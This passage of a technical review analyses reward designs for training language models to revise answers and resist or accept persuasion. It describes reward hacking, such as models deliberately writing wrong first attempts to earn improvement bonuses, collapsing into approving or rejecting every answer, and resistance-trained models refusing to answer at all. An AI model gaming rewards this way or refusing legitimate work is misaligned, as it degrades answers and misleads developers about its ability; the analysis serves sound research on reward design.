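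Even so, first attempts did not get worse, perhaps because γ was 0.5 rather than 0. With γ = 0, a wrong first attempt earns more reward than a right one whenever f > k − 1, which holds for practically any model. With γ = 0.5, it earns more only when f > k − 0.5. After CoCoS training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 96% of its right programs, so wrong first attempts would have earned more only if it repaired over 46% of its avoidable errors. It fixed 20% of its actual errors. Avoidable errors may be easier to repair, so this does not prove that wrong first attempts earned less, but any gain from them was much smaller than it would have been with γ = 0.

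On MBPP, this model scored 45.0% at first and 54.2% after review. It corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of all problems and spoiled right ones on 1.8%. Its first attempts had scored 9.0% just before reinforcement learning, but comparing against that score exaggerates the improvement, because the original model scored 43.8% when its prompt included three worked examples.

Part of the gain came from CoCoS rewarding the share of tests that a program passes, which means the model loses credit if a revision passes fewer tests than before. When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test, the first attempt was again right 45.0% of the time, but the second was right only 51.2% of the time.

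The results were sensitive to γ. When γ is 1, the reward depends only on the final answer, and the model did not learn to correct itself. When γ is 2, the reward is r₁ + r₂, which is higher for two right answers than for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but training became unstable. The researchers attribute the instability to credit assignment, because the combined reward does not show which attempt earned it.

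The last row of the chart table shows a similar remedy, where the reward was r₂ + 0.5 × r₁, plus 0.1 for an improvement. The first-attempt score recovered to 85.0, but the model repeated its code in more than half of cases and improved as many charts as it made worse.

This reward still has a loophole. Lowering the first score by d reduces the reward by 0.5 × d and can add 0.1, so it raises the total whenever d is below 0.2. For example, making the first chart score one point lower out of 100 would lose 0.005 and gain 0.1. The model did not learn this strategy in training, perhaps because making a chart slightly worse and then slightly better takes more control than making it very bad. Because a model can miss an exploit like this, its good behaviour is not evidence that the reward is sound.

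### Sharing one first attempt

Tang and colleagues had more success when they separated the two attempts. In the first stage of their method, the model writes one version of the code and then eight different revisions of it. GRPO compares the revisions with one another and trains the model only on those. Because all eight start from the same code, none can score higher by having a worse first attempt.

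This arrangement also cancels SCoRe's improvement bonus. Suppose revision i scores r₂ᵢ and the shared first attempt scores r₁. With the bonus, the revision's reward is

Rᵢ = r₂ᵢ + α × (r₂ᵢ − r₁) = (1 + α) × r₂ᵢ − α × r₁.

The term α × r₁ is the same for every revision in the group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean:

Rᵢ − mean(R) = (1 + α) × [r₂ᵢ − mean(r₂)].

The standard deviation grows by the same factor, 1 + α. Dividing one by the other gives

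advantage = [r₂ᵢ − mean(r₂)] / standard deviation(r₂),

which contains neither α nor r₁.

The cancellation is exact if the KL penalty stays outside the reward. If GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, r₁ still drops out, but the factor 1 + α remains and makes the updates larger. Tang's group instead used a bonus that adds a fixed amount for any improvement. With right-or-wrong scores, this bonus would cancel too, but with graded chart scores it would give extra credit to revisions that narrowly beat the original.

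Training only on shared first attempts taught revision, but it left first attempts weaker. A second stage trained both attempts on the final score alone.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared first attempt only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Then both attempts, final score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
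| Then both attempts, with bonus and half of first score | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 81.1 |

The best result used no improvement bonus at any point. Adding the bonus and the first attempt's score to the reward in the second stage eliminated the gain from revision, and the model went back to repeating its code. This run added both terms at once, so we can't tell which one caused the harm. The first attempt's score is the more likely cause, because it directly rewards a good first version, and the earlier run with only the bonus had almost no repetition.

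This remedy replaces a single, simple training run with two stages. The first stage uses most of its samples on revisions and improves first attempts only indirectly. The second stage reintroduces a shared score, which again pushes the model to stop revising. For the full model, which also used a larger model to judge the charts, the two stages took 61 and 73 hours on 128 graphics processors, with 32 more running the judge.

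### Weighting attempts by what they add

*Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which a checker tells the model after each attempt whether its answer was right. The exchange stops at the first right answer, so the model can't replace it with a wrong one. The goal is to answer correctly within a fixed number of attempts.

If all attempts share the reward for the final result, a wrong first answer followed by a right one gets the same reward as a right first answer. The wrong answer gets no extra reward, but the update still reinforces it. The obvious fix is to normalise rewards separately for each attempt, comparing first attempts only with other first attempts at the same question, and second attempts only with other second attempts.

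That puts too much weight on the first attempt. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt is right, and p₂ the chance that the second is right after a failure. The chance of succeeding within two attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

A small rise in p₁ raises final accuracy by only (1 − p₂) times as much. If the second attempt repairs 80% of failures, raising first-attempt accuracy by one point raises final accuracy by 0.2 points. The calibrated method, CAL-GRPO, therefore multiplies the first attempt's advantage by an estimate of 1 − p₂ from the other samples in the group. With more than two attempts, the multiplier is the chance that all the later ones fail.

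On MATH, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved the most problems within two attempts under the calibrated method, fewer under separate normalisation, and the fewest under the shared score. Most of the calibrated method's advantage came from better second attempts. Separate normalisation needed the fewest attempts per problem, so it may suit a developer who cares more about saving compute. Each MATH curve comes from a single run, though Ildiz and colleagues repeated some maze experiments five times.

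Separate normalisation did worst on an artificial route-finding task, where even the shared score beat it. In one version, one of two states near the end of the route is a trap, chosen at random for each exchange, so the model has to guess on its first attempt. Two independent guesses would succeed 75% of the time, and a model can do better only by using what it learned from the first failure. Success stalled near 75% during training, and the calibrated method got past that level first. A failed attempt can therefore be useful, but a rule that scores each attempt only on its own correctness still penalises it.

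The calibrated weight never becomes negative, so it doesn't reward errors. But it approaches zero as repairs become reliable, and training then does little to prevent first mistakes. Ildiz and colleagues prove that the calibrated updates are correct on average if each attempt depends only on the question and the attempt's number. The proof therefore doesn't cover models that use earlier attempts to improve later ones, which is what the method is meant to train.

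The same reasoning applies to review without feedback, where a model can also change right answers to wrong ones. If it keeps right answers with probability k and fixes wrong ones with probability f, each extra point of first-attempt accuracy raises final accuracy by k − f points. For Gemini 1.5 Flash after SCoRe training, the gain is 0.977 − 0.145, or about 0.83 points. A reward for final accuracy alone would therefore favour a good first attempt unless the model fixed wrong answers more often than it kept right ones.

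### Charging for extra tries

Another way to discourage deliberate errors is to make every additional attempt cost something. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, trained a model that answers questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. During training, it could submit several answers. After each one, it received a score for how closely the answer matched the reference, and if the score was too low, it could continue searching. The reward for correctness was

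r × α^T,

where r is the answer's score, T is the number of submissions and α is at most 1. This α is a discount, unrelated to SCoRe's bonus. If it were 0.9, a right answer would earn 0.90 on the first try, 0.81 on the second and 0.73 on the third. An avoidable error can then never raise the reward, but repairing a real one still earns more than giving up.

In tests, both models could submit only one answer. The model that could submit several answers during training scored 70.9% on HotpotQA, and the model that could submit only one scored 67.3%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they scored 78.9% and 76.0%. Each test had 512 questions, so the differences amount to about 19 and 15 questions, which chance could explain. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the discount, because the models differed in whether they could resubmit during training.

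The discount reduces the reward for repairing an honest mistake as much as for repairing an avoidable one. That does little harm when the model learns from each score whether to continue. In review without feedback, the model always makes two attempts, so a penalty on the number of attempts would be the same for every conversation and have no effect. A developer would have to penalize changing the answer instead. The model would then need more doubt about its first answer before revising raised its expected reward, which would push it towards never revising.

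### Which figure exposes the exploit

The usual measures of self-correction make the exploit look like success. In the chart run with the bonus alone, the score rose by 17.6 points between attempts, the model almost never repeated itself, and it made few charts worse. The final score was slightly higher than without the bonus, and only the first attempt's score revealed the problem.

That score should be compared with the score of a model trained on single answers with the same data and scoring. Tang and colleagues trained such a model using only the format and rule-based scores, as in their bonus experiments, and it reached 84.8 with one attempt. The model that learned to get its first attempt wrong scored 66.7 at first and 84.3 after revision, so it did slightly worse with two attempts than the other model did with one. The best two-stage model scored 86.0, which was better than single-answer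 training, but by much less than the gap between its own two attempts.

A comparison with the model before training is less reliable, because training can raise first-attempt accuracy and still leave it lower than it could have been. Abbasloo and Cheng give average first-answer accuracy across nine tests, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 27.0 |
| Accuracy only | 54.1 | 37.0 |
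| SCoRe | 55.3 | 32.9 |
| Arguing against its own answer | 55.6 | 36.9 |

Their own method does not appear to sacrifice the first answer on either model. SCoRe improved Gemma's first answers by 5.9 points, but they were still 4.1 points below those of the model trained only for accuracy.

A shortfall like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model made errors deliberately. SCoRe's reward gives the first attempt no credit for being wrong, and the shortfall has other possible explanations. Half of Gemma's training steps kept its first attempts close to the starting model's, and the results varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

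The fix rate can help distinguish a model that errs deliberately from one that has merely learned less about first attempts. The first should repair its errors unusually often, because it could have answered those questions correctly, while the second should still struggle to fix them. The CoCoS researchers also trained a version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B that optimised only the second attempt. On MBPP, its score rose 19.0 points after review, from 36.4% to 55.4%. CoCoS gained only 12.2 points but scored higher on both attempts, rising from 48.2% to 60.4%. The second-attempt-only version's reward gave the first attempt no credit for the repair, so its larger gain probably reflects neglected first attempts rather than deliberate errors.

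## Teaching a model to judge before it revises

Most of the methods described so far make the model write a second attempt every time, so it can keep an answer only by writing it out again. In verdict-first revision, the model judges its first answer and writes a new solution only if it judges that answer wrong. During training, the answer checker can score this verdict by comparing it with whether the first answer was right, so the model gets credit for keeping an answer only when it was right.

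### How wrong verdicts become breaks and missed fixes

When the model can change an answer only after rejecting it, the two rates become

fix rate = share of wrong answers rejected × chance that the rewrite is right

break rate = share of right answers rejected × chance that the rewrite is wrong.

*PAG* trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. The table shows its MATH500 results for two trained models, scaled to 1,000 problems.

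| Model | Right at first | Of these, rejected | Wrong at first | Of these, rejected | Net gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 622 | 55 | 378 | 249 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 803 | 47 | 197 | 151 | 20 |

The paper doesn't report break rates, but these figures set upper limits. The smaller model can't have broken more than the 55 right answers it rejected, so its break rate was at most 8.8%. For the larger model, the limit is 5.8%. The smaller model fixed between 30 wrong answers, if it broke none, and 85, if it broke all 55, so its fix rate was between 8% and 22%.

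Rewriting was a bigger obstacle than judging for the smaller model. It approved 129 wrong answers, which it then had no chance to fix, but it rejected at least 164 others and failed to correct them.

The verdicts' overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. The larger model correctly judged 90.7% of its answers, but a model that approved every answer would have scored 80.3% without fixing any.

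### Structured Reasoning: training the verdict first

Han and colleagues train three small models to write an answer, then a critique that ends in T or F, and then a revised solution if the critique ends in F. They begin with supervised fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples. Each example contains a first answer and a critique, followed by a correction only if the answer is wrong. They don't train on the tokens of wrong first answers, so the models learn to respond to mistakes without learning to write them.

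Two stages of GRPO follow. Stage I gives 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a correct verdict on that answer and 0.1 for a well-formed output. A right answer judged right therefore earns 2.1, and a wrong answer judged wrong earns 1.1. The updates apply to the answer and the critique but not to any revised solution.

Stage I made the models much better at recognising their errors. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own answers to MATH500 and AIME 2024, where it answered each of the 30 AIME problems ten times. The counts are worked out from the published percentages and exclude a few answers without a readable verdict.

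| Test | Training | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | None | 350 of 377 (93%) | 34 of 122 (28%) |
| MATH500 | Stage I | 366 of 393 (93%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| AIME 2024 | None | 33 of 33 (100%) | 124 of 267 (46%) |
| AIME 2024 | Stage I | 23 of 32 (72%) | 250 of 262 (95%) |

On MATH500, the model more than doubled the share of its errors that it caught, without rejecting more of its right answers. On AIME, it rejected a larger share of both its wrong and its right answers. This did little harm on such a hard test, because 250 of the 259 answers it rejected were wrong.

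Better verdicts alone did not raise accuracy. Across four mathematics tests, the same reconstruction gives 1,081 right first answers after Stage I, while the reported final accuracies correspond to 1,072 right answers. The model had rejected 999 wrong answers and 158 right ones. To end at 1,072, it can have fixed at most 149 of the wrong answers (15%), and that many only if it spoiled all 158 right ones. This assumes that the reconstructed and reported figures describe the same outputs. For the untrained model, the two agree to within one answer on every test. The result is unsurprising, because Stage I trained the model to find errors but not to repair them.

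### Four prices for a revision

Stage II trains revision. It gives 1 point for a right final answer and adds a term that depends on what the revision did. If the model doesn't revise, this term is zero. The table shows the values from the paper's appendix, without the format reward.

| First answer and what happened to it | Revision term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right, left alone | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, fixed | −0.1 | 0.9 |
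| Right, rewritten and still right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, left alone | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, rewritten and still wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right, broken | −0.5 | −0.5 |

These values don't quite match the paper's description of the reward. Han and colleagues say that it rewards successful corrections, but even a successful correction gets a penalty of 0.1. They also say that breaking a right answer is penalized more than rewriting it needlessly, but the penalty for both is 0.5. Breaking the answer is worse only because the model also loses the point for a right final answer.

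The reward penalizes a failed repair less than a needless rewrite, even though a failed repair leaves the user with a wrong answer. This is probably because the model was right to reject the original answer, and a heavy penalty would teach it to leave wrong answers alone. A needless rewrite starts when the model misjudges a correct answer as wrong, so it is penalized for that mistake even if its final answer is right.

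Even the smaller penalty can discourage useful revision. Suppose the model knows that its answer is wrong and would fix it with probability f. Leaving it alone earns 0, and rewriting it earns on average

0.9 × f − 0.3 × (1 − f) = 1.2 × f − 0.3.

This is positive only if f is above 25%. For an answer that is wrong with probability p, rewriting pays if

p × (1.2 × f − 0.3) > (1 − p) × (1.5 − k),

where k is the chance that a right answer is still right after a rewrite. The table shows how sure of an error the model must be when k is 80%.

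| Chance of fixing a wrong answer | Threshold under plain accuracy | Threshold under Stage II |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | never worthwhile |
| 40% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 29% | 70% |
| 75% | 21% | 54% |

After Stage I, Qwen2.5-7B fixed at most 15% of the wrong answers it rejected on the four tests. If it did no better on the training problems, Stage II began by rewarding it for revising less. Stage II also stops scoring the verdict, so when the model can't fix a wrong answer, it earns more by approving it, even if it could have recognised the mistake. The paper's tables of verdict accuracy end with Stage I, so they don't show whether this happened.

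### Does Structured Reasoning pay for a wrong first answer?

In Stage II, the updates apply to every part of the output, including the first answer. In the chart experiments, the same condition let the model gain reward by making deliberate errors and then fixing them. The published values narrowly prevent this here, because a right answer left alone earns 1.0 and a wrong answer that the model fixes earns 0.9. If a fix added 0.1 instead of subtracting 0.1, the total would be 1.1, and fixing a deliberate error would earn more than leaving a right answer alone.

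The best check would be the finished model's first-attempt accuracy, but Han and colleagues report only final accuracy. The table gives this as a percentage, averaged over eight tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 34.1 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on structured examples | 39.2 | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| The same, then Stage I | 43.9 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| The same, then Stages I and II | 48.0 | 39.8 | 34.3 |
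| GRPO without verdicts or revision | 46.6 | 39.0 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning, then GRPO | 46.7 | 39.0 | 33.4 |

The full method beat the better of the two GRPO baselines by 0.7 to 1.3 points. A serious loss of first-attempt accuracy is therefore unlikely, since the model would have had to offset it with an unusual number of fixes. But we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from revision, because Stage II also trains the first answer. The method also shortened the output, by nearly half on MATH500 for the 3-billion-parameter model, because the model stops once it has approved its answer.

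Han and colleagues also trained each model with a single reward for final accuracy instead of the two stages, and all three models did worse. This comparison supports the method as a whole, but it changes both the order of training and the rewards, so it can't separate their effects.

They varied the weights on Qwen2.5-3B and measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests. Halving the weight on first-answer accuracy in Stage I cut the average from 26.0% to 13.1%. Halving the weight on the verdict raised the average to 27.7%. They conclude that accuracy should remain the main objective and that the verdict works best as a supplement.

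The rewards suggest a more specific explanation. A right first answer earns the accuracy weight, plus the verdict weight if the model approves it. A wrong one earns the verdict weight if the model rejects it. The benefit of answering correctly is therefore

accuracy weight + verdict weight × (share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers rejected).

On AIME 2024, the model trained with equal weights approved 4 of its 8 right answers and rejected 281 of its 287 wrong ones. At those rates, the benefit of a right answer over a wrong one is 0.52 with equal weights, 0.76 with half the verdict weight, and 0.02 with half the accuracy weight. On hard problems, the model trained with half the accuracy weight could therefore earn almost as much from a wrong answer that it recognised as from a right one. The approval rate is based on only eight right answers, but the order of the three benefits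 matches the order of the measured accuracies.

Stage II was less sensitive. Doubling the weight of either the revision term or final accuracy lowered the average from 31.0% to just under 30%, even though the first change raises the lowest worthwhile fix rate from 25% to 43% and the second lowers it to 14%.

### When one score covers the whole output

GRPO applies one advantage to every token it trains in an output. When the reward has several parts, a correct output can score below its group's average and a failed one can score above it. The table shows two invented groups of eight outputs, scored with the Stage II values.

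| Question | Outputs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 right, left alone | 1.0 | +0.46 |
| Easy | 1 wrong, fixed | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| Easy | 1 right, rewritten and still right | 0.5 | −2.59 |
| Hard | 6 wrong, rewritten and still wrong | −0.3 | −0.58 |
| Hard | 2 wrong, approved | 0 | +1.73 |

On the easy question, all eight final answers are right, yet training makes the successful repair less likely. It also strongly penalizes the output with the needless rewrite, including its correct first solution. On the hard question, all eight final answers are wrong, and training makes the two outputs in which the model approved its mistake more likely. If the reward had depended only on final accuracy, neither question would have caused an update.

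Stage I has a similar problem. Suppose all eight first answers to a question are wrong and the model rejects three of them. Those three outputs get an advantage of +1.29 for their correct verdicts. Because the update covers the answer as well as the critique, it also makes those three wrong answers more likely.

### A separate reward for each answer and verdict

*PAG* avoids this by giving every answer and every verdict its own reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training applies each reward only to the answer or verdict it scores, not to earlier steps. Second attempts also get an improvement bonus like SCoRe's. The method uses PPO, starts from ordinary chat models without extra fine-tuning, and allows at most one revision.

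The researchers changed these rules one at a time, and three of the changes led to different failures.

**Training also credited the verdict with the rewards that followed it.** As a result, the model began to call every answer wrong. Rejecting a right answer loses the point for a correct verdict, but it gives the model another attempt, which will probably earn a point. Suppose a rewrite fixes 15% of wrong answers and keeps 90% of right ones. Ignoring any bonus, rejecting an answer then earns more reward on average than accepting it if the answer is more than 8% likely to be wrong. If the verdict is credited only with its own reward, that threshold is 50%.

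**When only the last output earned a reward, the model began to call every answer right.** Whether the exchange ended with a verdict or a new answer, this was equivalent to rewarding final accuracy. The model collapsed into never revising, giving the verdict "correct" instead of copying the answer.

The first answer earned no reward for being right, but it was still credited with the verdict's reward. The model could therefore gain by writing an arbitrary first answer that was easy to recognise as wrong, which it then corrected in the second attempt. This is the same deliberate-error exploit as before.

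With all the rewards in place, the model kept changing its answers on the second attempt. The share of second answers that differed from the first fell quickly under plain two-attempt training, fell less under SCoRe, and stayed much higher under PAG. The researchers also trained a version that gave a verdict but revised every answer regardless, and its share fell quickly too. So the verdict helps only if it controls whether the model revises. Selection may explain part of the difference, since under PAG the model mostly gives a second answer when the first is wrong, and wrong answers are the most likely to change.

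The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in per cent, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, first | Llama 3 8B, final | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first | Qwen2.5-1.5B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 26.6 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| Single answers | 32.4 | 32.4 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Two attempts, no verdict | 33.3 | 35.4 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| SCoRe | 32.0 | 35.2 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| PAG | 35.1 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

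PAG had the highest final accuracy on both models, by a little over one point, without lowering first-attempt accuracy. When the researchers added a third attempt to the training without verdicts, to match the amount of text PAG can generate, Qwen reached 64.5%, still slightly below its accuracy with PAG.

Plain two-attempt training did as well as SCoRe in this comparison, even though the model changed its answers less and less often. Review still gained it about two points, so revision can still be useful when changes become much rarer. The researchers wrote their own version of SCoRe with a bonus of 1 and report that raising the bonus to 5 or 10 didn't improve results, which adds to the doubts about how much SCoRe's bonus contributes.

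Some of PAG's gains in judgement are probably gains in following instructions. In *PAG*'s tests before training, Qwen2.5-7B approved 57.8% of its right answers on MATH500 and rejected 14.3% of its wrong ones. Han and colleagues measured the same model on the same test at 93% and 28%. The *PAG* figures are probably lower because many verdicts lacked the required closing sentence and were counted as errors. After SCoRe training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly judged only 8.2% of its answers, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. After PAG training, Qwen2.5-7B approved 94.2% of its right answers and rejected 76.4% of its wrong ones, an improvement on both sets of earlier measurements.

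The model can also use its trained verdict to choose among answers, by generating several solutions and submitting the one it rates most likely to be correct. This beat majority voting by about 1 point on MATH500 and 1.5 points on AIME 2024.

### Scoring the steps or only the outcome

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to alternate between writing a solution and judging it, within one response, until it approves a solution. The model is first fine-tuned on 3,100 to 4,600 examples, each with one to four solutions, with more for harder problems. The failed solutions come from the model itself, and it learns to imitate only the verdicts and the final, correct solution.

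For the verdicts, the researchers wanted checks that examine an answer without solving the problem again, for example by working backwards from it. Language models rarely do this unprompted. Only 32 of 100 checks by a version of GPT-4 were of this kind, and an explicit instruction raised the number to 61. They then compared models trained on each kind of check, with these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500:

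| Kind of check | Right first answers approved | Wrong first answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem again | 91.2% | 56.7% |
| Checking without solving it again | 82.8% | 68.0% |

Ma and colleagues chose the model that checks answers without solving the problem again because its errors are more balanced, but that isn't necessarily an advantage. If 800 of 1,000 first answers are right, a model that solves the problem again rejects about 70 right answers and 113 wrong ones. A model that only checks rejects about 138 right answers and 136 wrong ones, so about half of its rewrites risk spoiling a right answer.

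They then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The process version gives +1 or −1 to each solution and each verdict separately, and sets a separate baseline for each history. For example, a solution that follows one failed attempt and a correct rejection is compared only with others that have the same history. An accurate verdict on a hard problem therefore can't make the wrong solution before it look good. The outcome version gives the whole response +1 if its last solution is right and −1 otherwise.

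| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 81.6 | 59.3 |
| Then process rewards | 83.4 | 62.0 |
| Then outcome reward | 84.4 | 62.4 |

Most of the gain from 51.0% to 81.6% can't have come from self-correction. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary long reasoning reached 80.2%, and the developer's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 83.2%. The model already had much of the ability, and almost any suitable training would have brought it out. Reinforcement learning added about three points to the average, and Ma and colleagues report that both versions of it raised the fix rate and lowered the break rate compared with fine-tuning alone.

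Process rewards improved overall verdict accuracy more, but the outcome reward consistently improved the two measures that most affect the final answer, which are the share of errors the model catches and the share of approved answers that are right. The outcome version's final answers were slightly more accurate here and two points more accurate on Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions were level on Qwen2-7B.

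The success of the outcome reward seems to contradict the result in *PAG*, where rewarding only the last output led the model to approve everything. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues had already taught their model to judge and repair its work, and a KL penalty kept it close to that behaviour. The PAG runs started from models that did neither well, and had no KL penalty. If a model already repairs errors well enough, revising raises its final accuracy, so a reward for final accuracy will keep it revising.

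Outcome and process scores can still reward needless length. In a version of the method that learned from stored responses, Ma and colleagues discarded any response that continued after the model had approved a right answer, to keep the model from exploiting the reward with very long outputs.

### Learning the verdict from pairs

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to give its verdict on each solution as a single token, which either stops the answer or starts a revision. It uses preference training instead of reinforcement learning. The model is shown two continuations of the same text and trained to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Stopping counts as better after a right solution, and revising counts as better after a wrong one. In a later stage, the revision token is followed by the reference solution.

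Teaching the model to judge answers first and correct them afterwards worked better than teaching both at once. Llama 3.2 1B scored 28.1% on GSM8K with two-stage training and 22.6% with one stage. The chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was also higher with two stages, at 76% compared with 71%. It had been slightly higher still before the correction stage, so learning to correct answers made the model slightly worse at judging them.

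The finished models were also somewhat more accurate than models fine-tuned on their own correct solutions, scoring 28.1% against 26.2% on GSM8K and, for Llama 3.1 8B, 33.6% against 30.8% on MATH500. Lee and colleagues don't report how many right answers the models changed to wrong ones, so it is unclear how much the verdicts helped prevent this.

Another experiment tested whether the model uses its first attempt when it revises or just solves the problem again. Revising did better than a fresh attempt, but the comparison favoured revision because the model always chose the most probable next token when it revised and sampled the fresh attempt at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling at that temperature can by itself lower a small model's accuracy.

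A one-token verdict also has a probability. Lee and colleagues use the probability to weight votes, which raised accuracy with eight samples from 33.2% to 33.9%. Their model revises whenever the revision token is more probable than the stop token. If making a right answer wrong were especially harmful, a developer could instead require a higher probability before the model revises, without retraining it.

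### The mix of right and wrong first attempts

A verdict reward teaches a model to leave right answers alone only if the training data contains some. If every first attempt in training is wrong, as in Kumar and colleagues' plain STaR runs, "wrong" is always the correct verdict. A high repair rate in such a setting doesn't measure how many right answers the model would spoil in ordinary use.

The proportion matters too, because a sensible verdict depends on how common errors are. Suppose half of the first attempts in training are wrong, and the model learns to reject an answer when it is more likely wrong than right. In use, 90% of its first attempts are right. Evidence that pointed equally both ways in training now leaves only a 10% chance of an error:

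(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 10%.

If the model keeps rejecting such answers, nine out of ten of those it rejects will be right. Too many easy problems in training would instead make the model approve too many answers.

Training a model on its current answers keeps the errors realistic and the mix of right and wrong answers closer to what it will meet, at least on similar problems. *PAG* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to give verdicts, once on a fixed set of its original answers and once on fresh answers generated during training. On a separate test of judging mathematical solutions, the model scored 72.0% with the fixed set and 78.1% with fresh answers. Full PAG training reached 78.5%, so practice at solving and revising added almost nothing to the model's judgement.

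## Holding and yielding when the answer is disputed

A neutral request to review an answer gives the model nothing new to evaluate, and the challenges in the FlipFlop experiment didn't either, because they contained no arguments. In ordinary use, a user or another program may propose a different answer and give reasons for it, so the model has a specific claim to check. Yielding can fix mistakes the model would not have found alone if the claim is right, but it can also lead the model to abandon a right answer if the argument is persuasive and wrong.

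### Capitulation and stubbornness

Abbasloo and Cheng define two errors by comparing the model's first answer, the challenger's answer and the model's final answer. Capitulation, a break that happens under challenge, means the first answer was right and the final answer is wrong. Stubbornness means the model's first and final answers are both wrong even though the challenger's was right.

Two rates describe how a model handles disputes in which exactly one side is right. The holding rate is how often the model ends on the right answer when its own first answer was right, and the yielding rate is how often it does so when the challenger was right. A model that ignores every challenge has a holding rate of 100% and a yielding rate of 0%. A model that accepts every challenge has the reverse, so the two rates average 50% for either model.

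Suppose training subtracts 0.5 each time a model gives up a right answer under challenge, and rewards nothing else. The model can avoid the penalty by rejecting every challenge, so it has no incentive to consider whether a challenge is right. Adding 1 point for a right final answer helps, but the reward still favours refusal. When the model's answer is right, holding it earns 1 and giving it up earns −0.5, a difference of 1.5. When the challenger is right, yielding earns 1 and refusing earns 0, a difference of 1. By the same threshold calculation as for unprompted revisions, yielding has the higher expected reward only if the challenger is more than 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60% likely to be right. A model that gives the challenger a 55% chance of being right should yield, but it would expect a higher reward for holding. Also subtracting 0.5 for refusing a right challenge brings the threshold back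 to 50%.

### Training against one error at a time

The clearest evidence on one-sided training comes from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions separately and then argue for up to four turns. At each turn, they prompted the model in several ways, for example to argue logically, appeal to emotion, defer to the other model or never change its answer, so each question produced a tree of possible conversations.

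Each reply earned 1 point if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers paired replies to the same message that gave different answers, and used preference training to make the higher-scoring one more probable. In some pairs the better reply resisted a wrong argument, and in others it accepted a right one. They trained one version of each model on only the resistance pairs, one on only the acceptance pairs, and one on equal numbers of both.

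They then tested the models on disputes about new trivia questions. The right response was to hold in half of the disputes and to yield in the other half. The table shows the holding and yielding rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Mistral 7B, holds | Mistral 7B, yields | Llama 3.1 8B, holds | Llama 3.1 8B, yields | Llama 3.1 70B, holds | Llama 3.1 70B, yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
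| None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Acceptance only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resistance only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both | 53.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training on resistance alone cut the yielding rate by roughly 40 to 48 points across the models. The average of the resistance and yielding rates fell to between 32% and 44%, worse than the 50% a model would get by never changing its answer. Training on both resistance and yielding examples gave the best average on all three models, and it raised both rates on the two Llama models. The test conversations came from the same procedure as the training data, which probably helped.

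When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues challenged the 70B model with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained version's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The version trained only to resist lost just 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9% because in some training runs it had learned to refuse to answer the questions at all. A test of resistance alone would have missed this damage. The version with balanced training went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

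Two other projects found the same overcorrection. *Resist and Update* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned only to resist pressure resisted all 125 challenges with unfamiliar wording, but its score for updating on evidence fell to 0.01 out of 1. Fine-tuning on both goals could match the researchers' own method on familiar kinds of example, but the model showed signs of having memorised templates.

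*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered incorrectly, with a simulated user who hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted between 27% and 47% of these corrections. Models trained with SMART, the paper's own reinforcement learning method, accepted between 65% and 80%. Because every suggestion was right, this test measures only willingness to yield. The researchers measured resistance to wrong suggestions separately.

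### A model that argues with itself

Abbasloo and Cheng, who work at Microsoft Research, avoid the need for stored conversations by having the model supply its own opponent. They call the method Self-Disagreement. Each training exchange has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
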